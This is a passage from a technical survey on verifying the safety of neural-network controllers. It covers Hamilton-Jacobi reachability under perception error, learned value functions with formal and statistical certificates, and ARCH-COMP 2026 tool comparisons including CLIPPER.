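The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline. The formula is simple enough that the worst perception error is always at one end of its range, so Lin and colleagues could compute the Hamiltonian exactly. They used a grid with 101 points per axis and a horizon of 20 seconds. Computing each value function took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

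Lin and colleagues set the limits on the perception error by running the network on images from the flight simulator X-Plane, recording its errors, and choosing limits wide enough to cover a given share of them. With limits that covered up to 99.68 per cent of the errors, an aircraft starting on the centreline stayed on the runway even if the errors always took their worst permitted values. With limits that covered 99.7 per cent, it could leave the runway.

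The network makes a new estimate for every image, and the result assumes that none of the errors exceeds the limits. The 99.68 per cent figure applies to a single image, so it is not the probability of staying on the runway. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and each has an independent 0.32 per cent chance of an error beyond the limits. Over 20 seconds, the chance of at least one such error is about 47 per cent. A single larger error might be harmless, but the analysis would no longer cover that run. The limits also describe simulated images, and errors could be larger on a real runway in rain.

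The analysis uses only the measured range of the perception network's errors, so it applies to a network of any size but leaves the most uncertain part of the system to testing.

Lin and colleagues also used the value function to improve the controller. They varied the two constants in its formula and computed the value at the start state for each combination, with limits that covered 99.7 per cent of the errors. Some combinations were safe where the original was not. Among the unsafe ones, a controller that reacts too strongly to sideways distance overcorrects when an estimate is wrong and runs off the runway. If it reacts too strongly to heading, the aircraft can drift sideways while its estimates show it to be well aligned.

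### A rover in the dark

The second case study has a neural network inside the control loop. A lunar rover drives at 1 m/s past obstacles at night and tracks its position with a camera. Turning on the headlights resets the position error to zero but uses a lot of energy. In the dark, the bound on the position error grows at 0.1 m/s in each direction, and the bound on the heading error grows at 0.02 rad/s.

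Lin and colleagues compared a planner with a neural network trained to imitate it. They had stored the planner's commands on a grid, so they could find its worst command by checking the entries. They bounded the network with α,β-CROWN. The grid had 100 points for each of the three state variables and for time, 100 million in all. Bounding the network took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and solving the equation afterwards took about 20 seconds.

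The network's tubes were larger than the planner's at every horizon. Part of the difference is real, since the network doesn't copy the planner perfectly, and part comes from loose bounds on its output. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

Lin and colleagues also searched for the planner's unsafe states by simulation, running 10,000 trajectories with random perception errors from every grid state and recording the lowest safety value. The simulations missed many states that the value function marked as unsafe, even though the estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, which is usually a sign that the sample is large enough. For several of the missed states, they used the value function to construct a sequence of errors that makes the rover crash, which shows that the danger there is real. The simulations probably missed these states because random errors tend to cancel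 out over time, whereas a crash may need errors that keep pushing the rover the same way.

Lin and colleagues then used the tubes to decide when the rover needs its lights. They computed the tube for a rover with its lights on and treated it as the failure set. For each state, they worked out how long the rover could drive in the dark before it might enter this set. When the rover started from the same states that had led to crashes, a policy based on these times kept it safe while leaving the lights off for long stretches. The policy turned the lights on slightly earlier for the network than for the planner.

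The paper calls the network's result conservative but sound, which is true of the exact solution to its equation. However, the computation used hj_reachability and evaluated the command limits on a grid, so its tubes, like other grid results, have numerical error that could make them too large or too small.

In the rover study, the error limit depends only on how long the lights have been off. Paudel and Borquez let it depend on the robot's motion as well, by adding the estimator's measure of its uncertainty to the state. In simulation, safety filters built this way nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred with ordinary filters. However, the added variables make the state much larger. A car with three state variables, all of them estimated, needs three numbers for the estimate and six for its uncertainty. A nine-dimensional grid is too large to compute, so the method depends on neural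 approximations of V.

### Comparison with set propagation

Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a set-propagation tool, on a simplified rover problem. The problem had one round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre, and the controller was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The perception error was at most 0.5 metres in each direction and 0.1 radians in heading.

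NNV computes forward sets, so to find the states that lead to the obstacle, it was run on the closed loop with time reversed, starting from the obstacle. Everett and colleagues had ruled this out for discrete-time loops, because reversing a step requires inverting the network. In continuous time, it only requires reversing the direction of motion at each state, which can be computed from the network's ordinary output.

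NNV bounded the network with star sets and the plant with zonotopes, and enclosed the result in a box after every step. To keep the boxes small, Lin and colleagues cut the obstacle set into 100 slices by heading. These were the volumes of the tubes, in square metres times radians:

| Horizon (seconds) | NNV 2.0 | Hamilton-Jacobi | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.9 | 27.4 | 1.86 | 4.1 |
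| 1.0 | 94.9 | 39.9 | 2.38 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 162.2 | 58.1 | 2.79 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 260.9 | 82.8 | 3.15 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | 365.3 | 115.3 | 3.17 | 3.6 |

NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. The Hamilton-Jacobi method, run on a graphics processor, took 17 seconds to bound the network and 10 seconds to solve the equation.

Lin and colleagues attribute the rising ratio to the wrapping effect. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because every tube includes the obstacle, whose volume is about 19.7. The last column gives the ratio with that volume subtracted from both tubes, and it shows no upward trend. NNV is still much more conservative on this problem, but most of the gap is already there after half a second.

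Boxing the set after every step explains some of it. When Lin and colleagues ran NNV without the boxes, the ratio at one second fell from 2.38 to 2.04. Beyond about one second, this version became impractical because the number of sets grew exponentially.

These results all come from one problem with three state variables and one set-propagation tool, in a configuration prone to wrapping. Lin and colleagues did not test tools such as POLAR-Express, which carry the dependence on the start state through the loop and might have come closer. The comparison is also between a sound over-approximation and an accurate estimate that might be slightly too small. It was possible only because the problem was small. Wang and colleagues ran POLAR-Express on plants with up to twelve state variables, and a twelve-dimensional grid with 101 points per axis would need about 10²⁴ points.

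## Learned value functions and their certificates

On a grid with 101 points per axis, one copy of the value function for six state variables takes 4.2 terabytes. A neural network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 530,000 weights, which fit in 2 megabytes, and three more state variables would add about 1,500 weights. The network takes a state and a time as input and outputs an approximate value V. The sign of V should show whether the controller can avoid failure, but training doesn't guarantee that the sign is right.

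### Training on the equation

The best-known method, DeepReach, comes from a 2021 paper by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin. It needs no solved examples, because it trains the network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation itself, as Lin and Bansal (2022) explain in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*. The exact value function satisfies this equation at every state and time, but a network usually leaves some error, called the residual. DeepReach samples random states and times, computes the residual at each from the network's derivatives, and adjusts the weights to shrink it. The loss also penalises any difference between V and l at the end of the horizon. Training starts there and gradually moves to earlier times, because earlier values depend on later ones.

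DeepReach uses sine activations instead of ReLUs. The Hamiltonian H depends on the gradient of V, and the gradient of a ReLU network jumps between linear pieces. A sine network is smooth, so it can represent gradients more accurately.

### Training by repeated updates

Reinforcement learning offers a way to learn V without its derivatives. In discrete time, the value of a state is the lower of two numbers, its own margin l(x) and the best value the controller can reach in one step:

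V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

An algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, but without a time horizon it may converge to a wrong answer. For example, if V is −100 everywhere and every margin is above −100, the equation holds exactly, even though this V marks every state as lost.

Jaime Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 with a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

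V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

Each update now multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most γ, so every initial guess leads to the same answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) write in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that this made standard reinforcement-learning algorithms usable for reachability.

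The discount also changes the value and can flip its sign. The car on the slippery road, at 4 m/s and 3 metres from the obstacle, can't stop in time, so its true value is −1. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and γ is 0.9, the discounted value is +0.9, because the collision comes late enough to carry little weight. With γ = 0.99 the value is −0.73, which has the correct sign. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that γ has to be below 1 for stable training but close to 1 for an accurate value.

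Their own method gets the same stability without a discount. It cuts the horizon into time slices and solves them backward. Within a slice, the value of a state is the smaller of l(x) and a weighted average of two values: the state's already known value in the next slice and the best value a short step away in the current slice. The weight on the current-slice value is below 1, so repeated updates converge as they do with a discount. As the steps shrink, the exact solution of this scheme approaches the true value function.

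### A method without gradients

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Like DeepReach, its method works backward from the end of the horizon, but it learns from simulated steps instead of derivatives.

To find the best command at a state, the method simulates one step with the highest and lowest permitted settings of each control input and keeps the setting that leads to the higher value. For each disturbance, it keeps the setting that leads to the lower value. Checking only the extremes is enough over a short step because the method requires equations of motion that are linear in the commands and disturbances. Another network learns to imitate these choices. The method divides the horizon into windows, each with its own networks. Once a window's networks are trained, they stay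 fixed and supply the end condition for the window before it.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on several very different problems. In the first, two cars meet at a bottleneck and one has to give way early in an eight-second horizon. All the starting states are safe by construction. The learned controllers succeeded in 99.7 per cent of 100,000 runs, against 2.5 per cent for MPC-DeepReach, a 2025 version of DeepReach that also trains on simulated trajectories, and 3.5 per cent for a reinforcement-learning method. The new method's reported false-positive rate of 100 per cent is an artefact. The rate is the share of failed runs that began in a state marked safe, and because every start was safe, all 286 failures count.

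In the second problem, a quadrotor with 13 state variables has to fly through a gate. The new controller succeeded from 4.8 per cent of random starts, and the next best method, a carefully tuned planner, succeeded from 2.1 per cent. Most random starts cannot succeed because gravity soon pulls the quadrotor past its limit on vertical speed.

The largest test has 80 state variables. One evolves on its own, and the controller can influence the other 79. The false-positive rate was 2.1 per cent for both the new method and MPC-DeepReach, and 26 per cent for reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues could measure these rates against an exact solution because the system decomposes into small parts. The test shows that training can cope with 80 state variables, but the decomposition makes it easier than an 80-dimensional problem whose parts all interact.

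They also trained a safety filter for F1Tenth racing, which uses one-tenth-scale cars. Its input is an overhead image of 128 × 128 pixels and a few numbers such as the car's speed. After about an hour of training on 20 simulated tracks, the filter supervised a badly tuned planner at more than 9 m/s. The car had no collisions in 50 trials, even on tracks the filter had not trained on. Without the filter, the planner crashed in about half of its trials. With only 50 trials, the true collision rate with the filter could still be as high as 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

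A retrained version then ran on a physical car at up to 1.5 m/s. Motion-capture cameras located the car, and a laptop ran the computations. The car completed ten laps without a collision, while the unfiltered planner collided three times in its first lap.

### What a small training loss leaves open

A small training loss does not prove that the states the network marks safe are safe, because the loss is an average over sampled points. If the residual is 1 on a millionth of the state space and zero everywhere else, its average is one-millionth, and few samples land in that region. The error can still spread beyond it, because V at earlier times depends on the values further along each trajectory.

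A learned value function can satisfy the equation at almost every point and still be wrong. For problems without a disturbance, Jang and Xiao (2026) proved in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that a function that matches l at the end of the horizon and satisfies the equation everywhere except at kinks can't lie below the true value function but can lie above it, so any errors are on the dangerous side. A smooth network has no kinks, but it can approximate one with a bend so narrow that random samples rarely hit it.

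Training can also converge to a useless value function. Lee and colleagues tried the original DeepReach on a model of a drone that moves vertically. Even at its best learning rate, the network marked nearly every state safe, and 81 per cent of the states it marked safe led to failure. MPC-DeepReach reduced that share to 1.4 per cent and Contract2Reach to 0.06 per cent. A user can discover such a failure by simulation, but the training procedure does not detect it.

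### Bounding the residual everywhere

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, replace the sampled loss with a proof. They write the equation in a slightly different form, ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, and look for two bounds. The first, e₁, limits the difference between V and l at the end of the horizon. The second, e₂, limits the residual at every state and time in the region of interest. If both hold, then at time *t* the network's value is within

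e₁ + e₂(T − t)

of the true one. To be safe, a user subtracts this amount from V and trusts only the states where the result is still positive.

Suppose a network for the car on the slippery road underestimates the braking distance by a fifth. At 4 m/s it marks distances from 3.2 metres upward as safe, although the car needs 4 metres to stop. With no time left the braking distance is zero, so e₁ = 0. The residual is −v/5, so e₂ = 0.8 for speeds up to 4 m/s. Over a two-second horizon the error bound is 1.6 metres, and after subtracting it we trust only distances beyond 4.8 metres. This is safe but somewhat too cautious, since the actual error is 0.8 metres. The bound is larger because it assumes that the residual stays at its maximum, while the residual actually shrinks as the car slows down.

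To establish e₁ and e₂, CARe uses dReal, an SMT solver, which either finds values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist. The formula describes a state and time at which the error is too large. Because dReal works with a small numerical tolerance, a counterexample it finds may not be real, but a result that none exists is a proof. After a counterexample, CARe resumes training with extra samples near it.

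Solanki and colleagues demonstrated this on a double integrator, which has two state variables. Their network had one hidden layer with 16 neurons, and the horizon was one second. They lowered the total error bound by 10 per cent after each success:

| Error bound | New training (seconds) | Solver (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 | 1,367 | proved |
| 0.27 | none | 22 | counterexample |
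| 0.27 | 181 | 2,735 | proved |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 | proved |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 | counterexample |

Further training couldn't bring the loss below 0.2187, so 0.243 was the best bound they could prove. The runs in the table took about three hours in total. A grid solver can solve a problem with three state variables in milliseconds, but it doesn't provide a proof. CARe's method applies in principle to any continuous-time reachability problem, but each added neuron complicates the formula, and dReal limits the network's size. The DeepReach networks of Lin and Bansal have 1,536 hidden neurons.

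### Proving that the safe set is invariant

A safety proof only has to show that the set of states the network marks safe is invariant and contains no failure states. The proof holds even if the network is wrong about how safe each state is or leaves out some safe states.

Yang and colleagues train value networks until a verifier can prove these two conditions over the whole state space. The controller is fixed in advance, and the verifier uses mixed-integer programming. Because each call to the verifier yields at most one counterexample, a faster search first removes as many as it can find. Their benchmark, Cersyve-9, has nine control tasks, and the method succeeded on all of them. Seven are listed here:

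| Task | State variables | Final proof (seconds) | Share of safe states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3.9 | 96% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 11.6 | 91% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 4 | 2.9 | 91% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 171.5 | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 311.9 | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |

Conservatism here means that the marked set leaves out states that are safe. Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the set, since the easiest way to remove a counterexample is to stop marking the states around it. For the robot arm, the set shrank to nothing until Yang and colleagues added a loss term that pulls a state back in if it is not a failure and leads into the set in one step.

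Proof time depends on the equations of motion and the networks as well as the number of state variables. The robot arm has the most state variables, but its equations of motion are linear. Yang and colleagues trained the networks to have fewer linear pieces. Without this training, three of the nine tasks exceeded a two-hour limit. The value networks have only two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

For plants with nonlinear equations, Yang and colleagues trained another network to imitate the plant and verified the value network against that imitation, so the theorem applies to the imitation rather than to the plant itself. They acknowledge this mismatch and leave exact verification to future work. For the robot dog, the imitating network models the plant and its controller together.

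The robot dog task also shows why verification is useful. Earlier researchers had used an unverified value network as a safety filter on a real robot dog. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this network marks as safe, even though the dog comes too close to an obstacle when it starts there. Their verified network marks the same state as unsafe.

### Certificates from random samples

None of the systems in these two studies has more than six state variables. Statistical certificates can handle systems with many more because they need only simulations. Lin and Bansal begin with a learned V and the controller that follows from its gradient. They draw N random states and simulate the loop from each. If any runs fail, the highest V among the starting states of the failed runs becomes a threshold, and only states above it still count as safe. They then draw N new states above the threshold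 and repeat the process until every run in a batch succeeds, which usually takes three or four rounds.

The number of samples has to satisfy

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

Then, with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the remaining set leads to failure. Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. Since ln(1/β) is 36.84, N = 2,000 × 37.84, or 75,683 after rounding up. If one state in a thousand led to failure, a batch of this size would contain about 76 such states on average, so a batch with none is strong evidence that the true share is smaller.

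Lowering the failure rate to be certified increases the number of samples needed far more than raising the confidence does. Certifying the same failure rate at 99.9 per cent confidence takes 15,816 samples, about a fifth as many as at the original confidence. Showing that at most one state in a million leads to failure would take 75.7 million samples at the original confidence.

In a problem with nine state variables, where three cars must avoid each other, the correction removed 26 per cent of the states that the network had marked safe. Lin and Bansal then tested a million random samples from the remaining states, and five led to failure.

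A single threshold for the whole state space can leave many safe states uncertified, because one badly learned region raises the threshold everywhere. Lin and Bansal showed this with a network they had deliberately undertrained for a single car. The network's errors clustered around one heading. When they sorted the states into ten groups by predicted error and gave each group its own threshold, the certified set grew by 35 per cent.

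They later published a variant based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks errors. Suppose we measure the network's error at 999 random states, then draw one more the same way. The new state's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is at most one in a thousand. A margin as large as the biggest measured error therefore covers the new state with at least 99.9 per cent probability. A smaller margin, which allows for a few outliers, keeps more of the safe set but gives a weaker guarantee.

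These statements hold only for states drawn from the same distribution as the samples. Lin and Bansal sample uniformly, so their ε is a share of the volume of the certified set. Real drives don't start from uniformly random states, so ε is not the probability that a particular drive ends in a crash. Lin and Bansal also simulate without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

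Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use the same formula during flight. In their simulated race, one drone has to overtake another and pass through a gate first, and the two drones together have 12 state variables. The method computes a cautious certified region in advance. When the drone leaves this region, the method samples states in a ball around the nearest point on the region's edge, shrinking the ball if needed, and certifies the ball if every run succeeds. The learned controller flies the drone inside a certified region, and a planner takes over elsewhere and tries to steer it back. Smith and colleagues report that their method succeeded more often over 500 starts than any method they compared it with.

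The certificate is weak. To keep sampling fast enough for use in flight, Smith and colleagues accept a failure probability of 10 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence, which takes 158 samples. Even so, an average control decision took 126 milliseconds on their workstation, longer than the 100 milliseconds between decisions. They also state that the 10 per cent applies to the states sampled for verification, not to those the drone meets in flight.

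### A quadrotor with ten state variables

Jang and Xiao try to train the network so that its errors fall on the safe side. They rely on a classical theorem about smooth functions. If such a function W never exceeds l, and ∂W/∂t + H is nonnegative wherever W marks a state safe, then every state W marks safe is safe, though W may miss other safe states.

Jang and Xiao's network outputs a slightly smoothed version of l minus a non-negative amount, so the first condition holds almost automatically. Training enlarges the marked set as far as it can and penalises violations of the second condition, including those found by a separate search. Jang and Xiao don't prove that the second condition holds everywhere, and they claim no formal soundness.

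The network reads only the obstacles near the robot, so it doesn't need retraining when they move. DeepReach needs a new network for each arrangement. In November 2026 Jang and Xiao compared the two methods on a simulated quadrotor flying among spheres, over a horizon of one second:

| Room | Safe set recovered, Jang and Xiao | Safe set recovered, DeepReach | Collisions, Jang and Xiao | Collisions, DeepReach |
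|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 99.5% | 100% | 0.004% | 0.10% |
| Many obstacles | 79.3% | 99.7% | 0.16% | 0.29% |
| Nine times the floor area | 96.4% | 99.8% | 0.025% | 13.2% |

The collision rate is the share of runs that start in a state marked safe, follow the network's safety controller and still hit something. With few obstacles, the new method cut this rate to about 4% of DeepReach's and lost almost none of the safe set. With many obstacles, it lost a fifth of the safe set and cut the collision rate by almost half. The network can handle at most six spheres at a time and merges any others into larger ones, which are often bigger than any it saw in training.

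Nobody can compute the true safe set on a grid with ten state variables, so "recovered" refers instead to the states from which at least one of 1,027 preset command sequences avoids every obstacle. The true safe set is larger, and the figures don't measure how much of the rest each method finds.

The 13.2 per cent figure overstates DeepReach's weakness. Jang and Xiao gave it the same amount of training for the large room as for the small ones. Also, only 0.7 per cent of the states it marked safe were outside the substitute set, so most of the collisions started from states where a safe command sequence existed but the controller derived from the marked set didn't follow one.

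The same study shows that a statistical correction can leave few states marked safe when the network is bad. When Jang and Xiao applied Lin and Bansal's threshold to every method, the share of states still marked safe in the large room was 78 per cent for their network and 4 per cent for DeepReach. In the full set of rooms of the original size, however, another method that also adapts to new obstacles kept more states marked safe after correction than theirs did.

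### Do rare failures matter?

The practical case for probabilistic bounds is strong. The formula for N doesn't contain the number of state variables, and the network can have any size. Smith and colleagues add that worst-case methods can be too conservative to be useful. A formal proof also covers only the plant model. If there is more than one chance in a thousand that the model is wrong in a way that matters, ruling out the last 0.1 per cent of failures within the model adds little.

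When there are many state variables, a region can span much of each variable's range and still take up a small share of the state space. With ten variables, a box that spans half of each range takes up 1/1,024 of the space, or just under 0.1 per cent. A certificate with ε = 0.001 for the whole space could therefore hold even if every state in that box led to failure.

The system may also visit such a region often. A safety filter, for example, intervenes mostly near the boundary of the safe set. In Jang and Xiao's full set of rooms with few obstacles, their network's collision rate was 0.01 per cent over all the states it marked safe, but 0.3 per cent over those within half a metre of a sphere. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in a 40-dimensional version of the system that Feng and colleagues used. MPC-DeepReach was the most accurate method by volume, with only 0.25 per cent of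 the states it marked safe leading to failure, but its boundary had the wrong number of separate curves on 72 of 100 two-dimensional slices.

Disturbances widen the gap. In the lunar rover study, simulations with random perception errors missed crashes that a deliberately chosen sequence of errors could cause. Sampling more starting states would not fix this, because the rare event is the sequence of errors. A sound bound is meant to cover such cases, but a sampled certificate leaves them out unless every simulation already includes the worst disturbance.

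One response is to sample from the states that the system visits in operation instead of sampling uniformly. This would make ε more relevant, but those states depend on the filter. If an engineer moves the filter's threshold because of the certificate, the system will visit different states, and the engineer has to draw new samples.

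## Tool competitions and measured conservatism

Sound tools don't depend on sampled starting states, but only experiments can show how often their bounds are too loose to give a verdict. The broadest evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, the annual benchmark exercise for verification tools. Its category for neural-network controllers began in 2019, and Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results.

### The 2026 results

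CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax took part in the competition, and the organisers ran all four on the same 64-core server. They call it a friendly competition and don't rank the tools. Each team chose its own settings for each benchmark.

The 12 benchmarks contain 23 instances, because some come with several controllers or starting conditions. The table covers eight of them. A number in brackets is how many pieces the team cut the start set into.

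| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| TORA cart, ReLU controller | 4 | verified, 9.0 s | verified, 2.9 s (12) | verified, 66 s (240) |
| Unicycle car | 4 | verified, 8.0 s | verified, 10.5 s | verified, 7.1 s (21) |
| Attitude control | 6 | verified, 5.2 s | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 7.2 s |
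| Airplane | 12 | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s (1,024) | smaller start set only, 10 s |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | unknown | no result | smaller start set only, 7 s |
| CartPole | 4 | smaller start set only, 227 s | unknown | no result |

CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 23 instances, CORA 20 and JuliaReach 15. Eight of the 23 are variants of one aircraft collision-avoidance problem, VerticalCAS. The fourth tool, immrax, which assumes that the network updates its command continuously, returned results for six instances. No tool settled docking or CartPole on the full start set.

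Those two benchmarks have only four state variables each, yet two tools verified the quadrotor, which has 12, so the number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The airplane also has 12, but it violates its specification. JuliaReach started one run from the highest value of every uncertain variable and found a violation within seven control periods. The airplane benchmark therefore tests the search for a counterexample and is not evidence that proofs scale to 12 variables.

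### Why the quadrotor, CartPole and docking are hard

The quadrotor has to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, or 50 control steps. Its three position coordinates and three velocities each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and its angles and rotation rates start at zero. The range of possible altitudes must therefore shrink from a width of 0.8 to at most 0.12, and the computed set has to shrink with it.

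The quadrotor's velocities are measured along its own axes, so the equations of motion rotate them through three angles to give its change in position. A set that rotates is prone to the wrapping effect, which probably explains part of the difference between the tools. CORA, whose polynomial zonotopes can rotate with the set, needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour.

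JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only when each of the six ranges was 100 times narrower, from −0.004 to 0.004. That smaller box has 1/100⁶, or one trillionth, of the volume of the full start set, so covering the full set would take a trillion such boxes. At ten seconds per box, this would take about 300,000 years of computing. Somewhat larger boxes might also work, so this estimate is an upper limit.

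CartPole is a pole balanced on a moving cart. Its controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, and between the eighth and tenth seconds the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular speed must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The tool must therefore follow the loop for 500 steps, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. An enclosure that grows by an unnecessary 1 per cent at each step is 1.6 times as wide as necessary after 50 steps and about 145 times as wide after 500. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail here because of the high control frequency. CORA succeeded after its team cut each start range to 40 per cent of its length, leaving 2.6 per cent of the original volume.

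In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another and has to keep its speed below a limit that gets stricter as the two draw closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Both coordinates of the system's position start between 70 and 106, and both components of its velocity start between −0.28 and 0.28. The equations of motion are linear, and the horizon is 40 steps. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, which is the only nonlinear one in the set.

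The start set also leaves almost no margin. At its nearest corner the distance is 99.0, so the limit is 0.403, and the highest starting speed is 0.396. Any enclosure that overstates the speed there by 2 per cent exceeds the limit before the spacecraft has moved. JuliaReach's proof covers half the velocity range, which raises the margin at that corner from 0.007 to 0.205. However, the specification can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds although the simulated runs looked stable. CORA would probably have failed with a linear limit as well.

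The 2024 competition offers some evidence that these controllers do what they should. GoTube, a statistical tool, computes a tube that contains all runs with a chosen level of confidence. According to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024), it passed the quadrotor in 8 seconds and CartPole in 40, both on the full start sets, but passed docking only with half the start radius. Its confidence level was 90 per cent, which is far too low for a safety case, but the CartPole result suggests that the "unknown" verdicts there come from loose bounds and not from a bad controller.

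### Progress since 2019

The 2019 competition tested three tools on five benchmarks, and each tool verified fewer than two on average. The fourth competition, reported in Manzanas Lopez (2022), tested four tools on ten benchmarks, and the results were much better than in any earlier year. The 2024 competition tested five tools on the current 12 benchmarks.

The verdicts have hardly changed since then. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes results comparable to those of 2024, and Sasaki and colleagues call the 2026 verdicts essentially unchanged from 2025. CROWN-Reach returned the same verdict in 2026 as in 2024 on all 22 of its instances, and its time on the quadrotor differed by less than a second.

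The tools have become faster on some benchmarks. CORA's time on the quadrotor fell from 215 seconds in 2024 to 33 in 2026. JuliaReach shows the largest gains over 2025, but some of them reverse an earlier slowdown. Its proof for the double pendulum took 25 minutes in 2024, 40 in 2025 and 14 in 2026. Changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code, which is partly why the team rewrote its libraries.

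### CLIPPER: splitting the plant and the network together

The best verifiers for a single network combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends this combination to the whole control loop. Two earlier tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, encode the plant and the network in one mixed-integer program. This preserves the dependencies between them, but the program becomes too large to solve when the network is big, and the encoding accepts only ReLU controllers. The new tool, CLIPPER, encloses the plant's equations as OvertPoly does but replaces the mixed-integer program with bound propagation.

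Suppose the plant's equations contain x², with x between −1 and 1. CLIPPER evaluates bounds on a grid, here the points −1, 0 and 1. Straight lines through the heights 1, 0 and 1 stay above x², and straight lines through 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75 stay below it. Bound propagation needs a single line on each side, so CLIPPER picks a slope for each and shifts the line until it clears all the grid heights. With slope 0 the result is

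−0.25 ≤ x² ≤ 1

which leaves a gap of 1.25. If CLIPPER splits the range at 0 and uses slope 1 on the right half, it gets

x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x

and the gap shrinks to 0.25. Every slope gives a sound bound, so CLIPPER can adjust the slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. The method also works directly on functions of several variables, such as a car's speed times the cosine of its heading.

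These pairs of lines or planes have the same form as the bounds on a ReLU, so CLIPPER can treat the network, the plant and all the time steps as one large computation and propagate bounds through it. By default it uses concrete analysis, which bounds the reachable states with a box after every step. It switches to symbolic analysis where the box is too large to prove the specification.

If the bound is still too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron's input range or the range of a state variable at any time step. For example, it can halve the range of a car's heading at step 15 and compute separate bounds for the rest of the run from each half. Verifiers for single networks have no equivalent to splitting a state variable this way, because a single network has no intermediate states. CLIPPER chooses among the possible splits by using gradients to estimate how much each would tighten the final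 bound.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from nine ARCH-COMP benchmarks. CLIPPER works in discrete time, so they replaced each plant's continuous motion with fixed time steps and adapted the other tools to do the same. The table compares CLIPPER with CORA, its closest competitor, and also gives the 2026 competition's verdict on the original continuous-time problem. A dash means the tool failed.

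| Instance | Specification after discretisation | CLIPPER (seconds) | CORA (seconds) | Continuous time, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | holds | 0.5 | 60 | verified |
| TORA, ReLU | holds | 0.7 | 2.0 | verified |
| TORA, sigmoid | fails | 0.3 | 17 | verified |
| TORA, tanh | fails | 0.1 | 1.4 | verified |
| Unicycle car | holds | 79 | 13 | verified |
| Single pendulum | fails | 0.2 | 0.7 | verified |
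| Airplane | fails | 15 | – | falsified |
| Attitude control | holds | 3.5 | – | verified |
| Quadrotor | holds | – | – | verified |
| Docking spacecraft | holds | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard | holds | 865 | 265 | verified |
| Navigation, robust | holds | 106 | 7.4 | verified |

CLIPPER solved ten instances, CORA eight and immrax seven. OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and CROWN-Reach solved four each. To solve an instance, a tool had to prove the specification or, where sampled runs had already shown that the specification fails, only compute a reachable set. Of the eight specifications that appear to hold, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five, so CLIPPER leads in proofs by one instance, attitude control.

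CORA's sets were usually tighter, with the smallest final volume on six instances, while CLIPPER had the smallest on two. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes and makes up for the looser shape by splitting more often. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that wrapping explains why CLIPPER was slower than CORA on the car and navigation problems, where the set turns with the vehicle's heading. CLIPPER was between 3.5 and 1,000 times faster than OvertPoly and OVERTVerify on the instances they support.

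### What the ablations show about CLIPPER

Akinwande and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the parts of the method. In the first, they bounded the car's equations in the usual way, breaking each product into simple operations and bounding them one at a time. After 15 steps, the final set had less than a third of the volume of CLIPPER's but took seven times as long to compute. With four state variables, this difference in volume amounts to about 35 per cent in the set's average width, so CLIPPER is somewhat less accurate but much faster.

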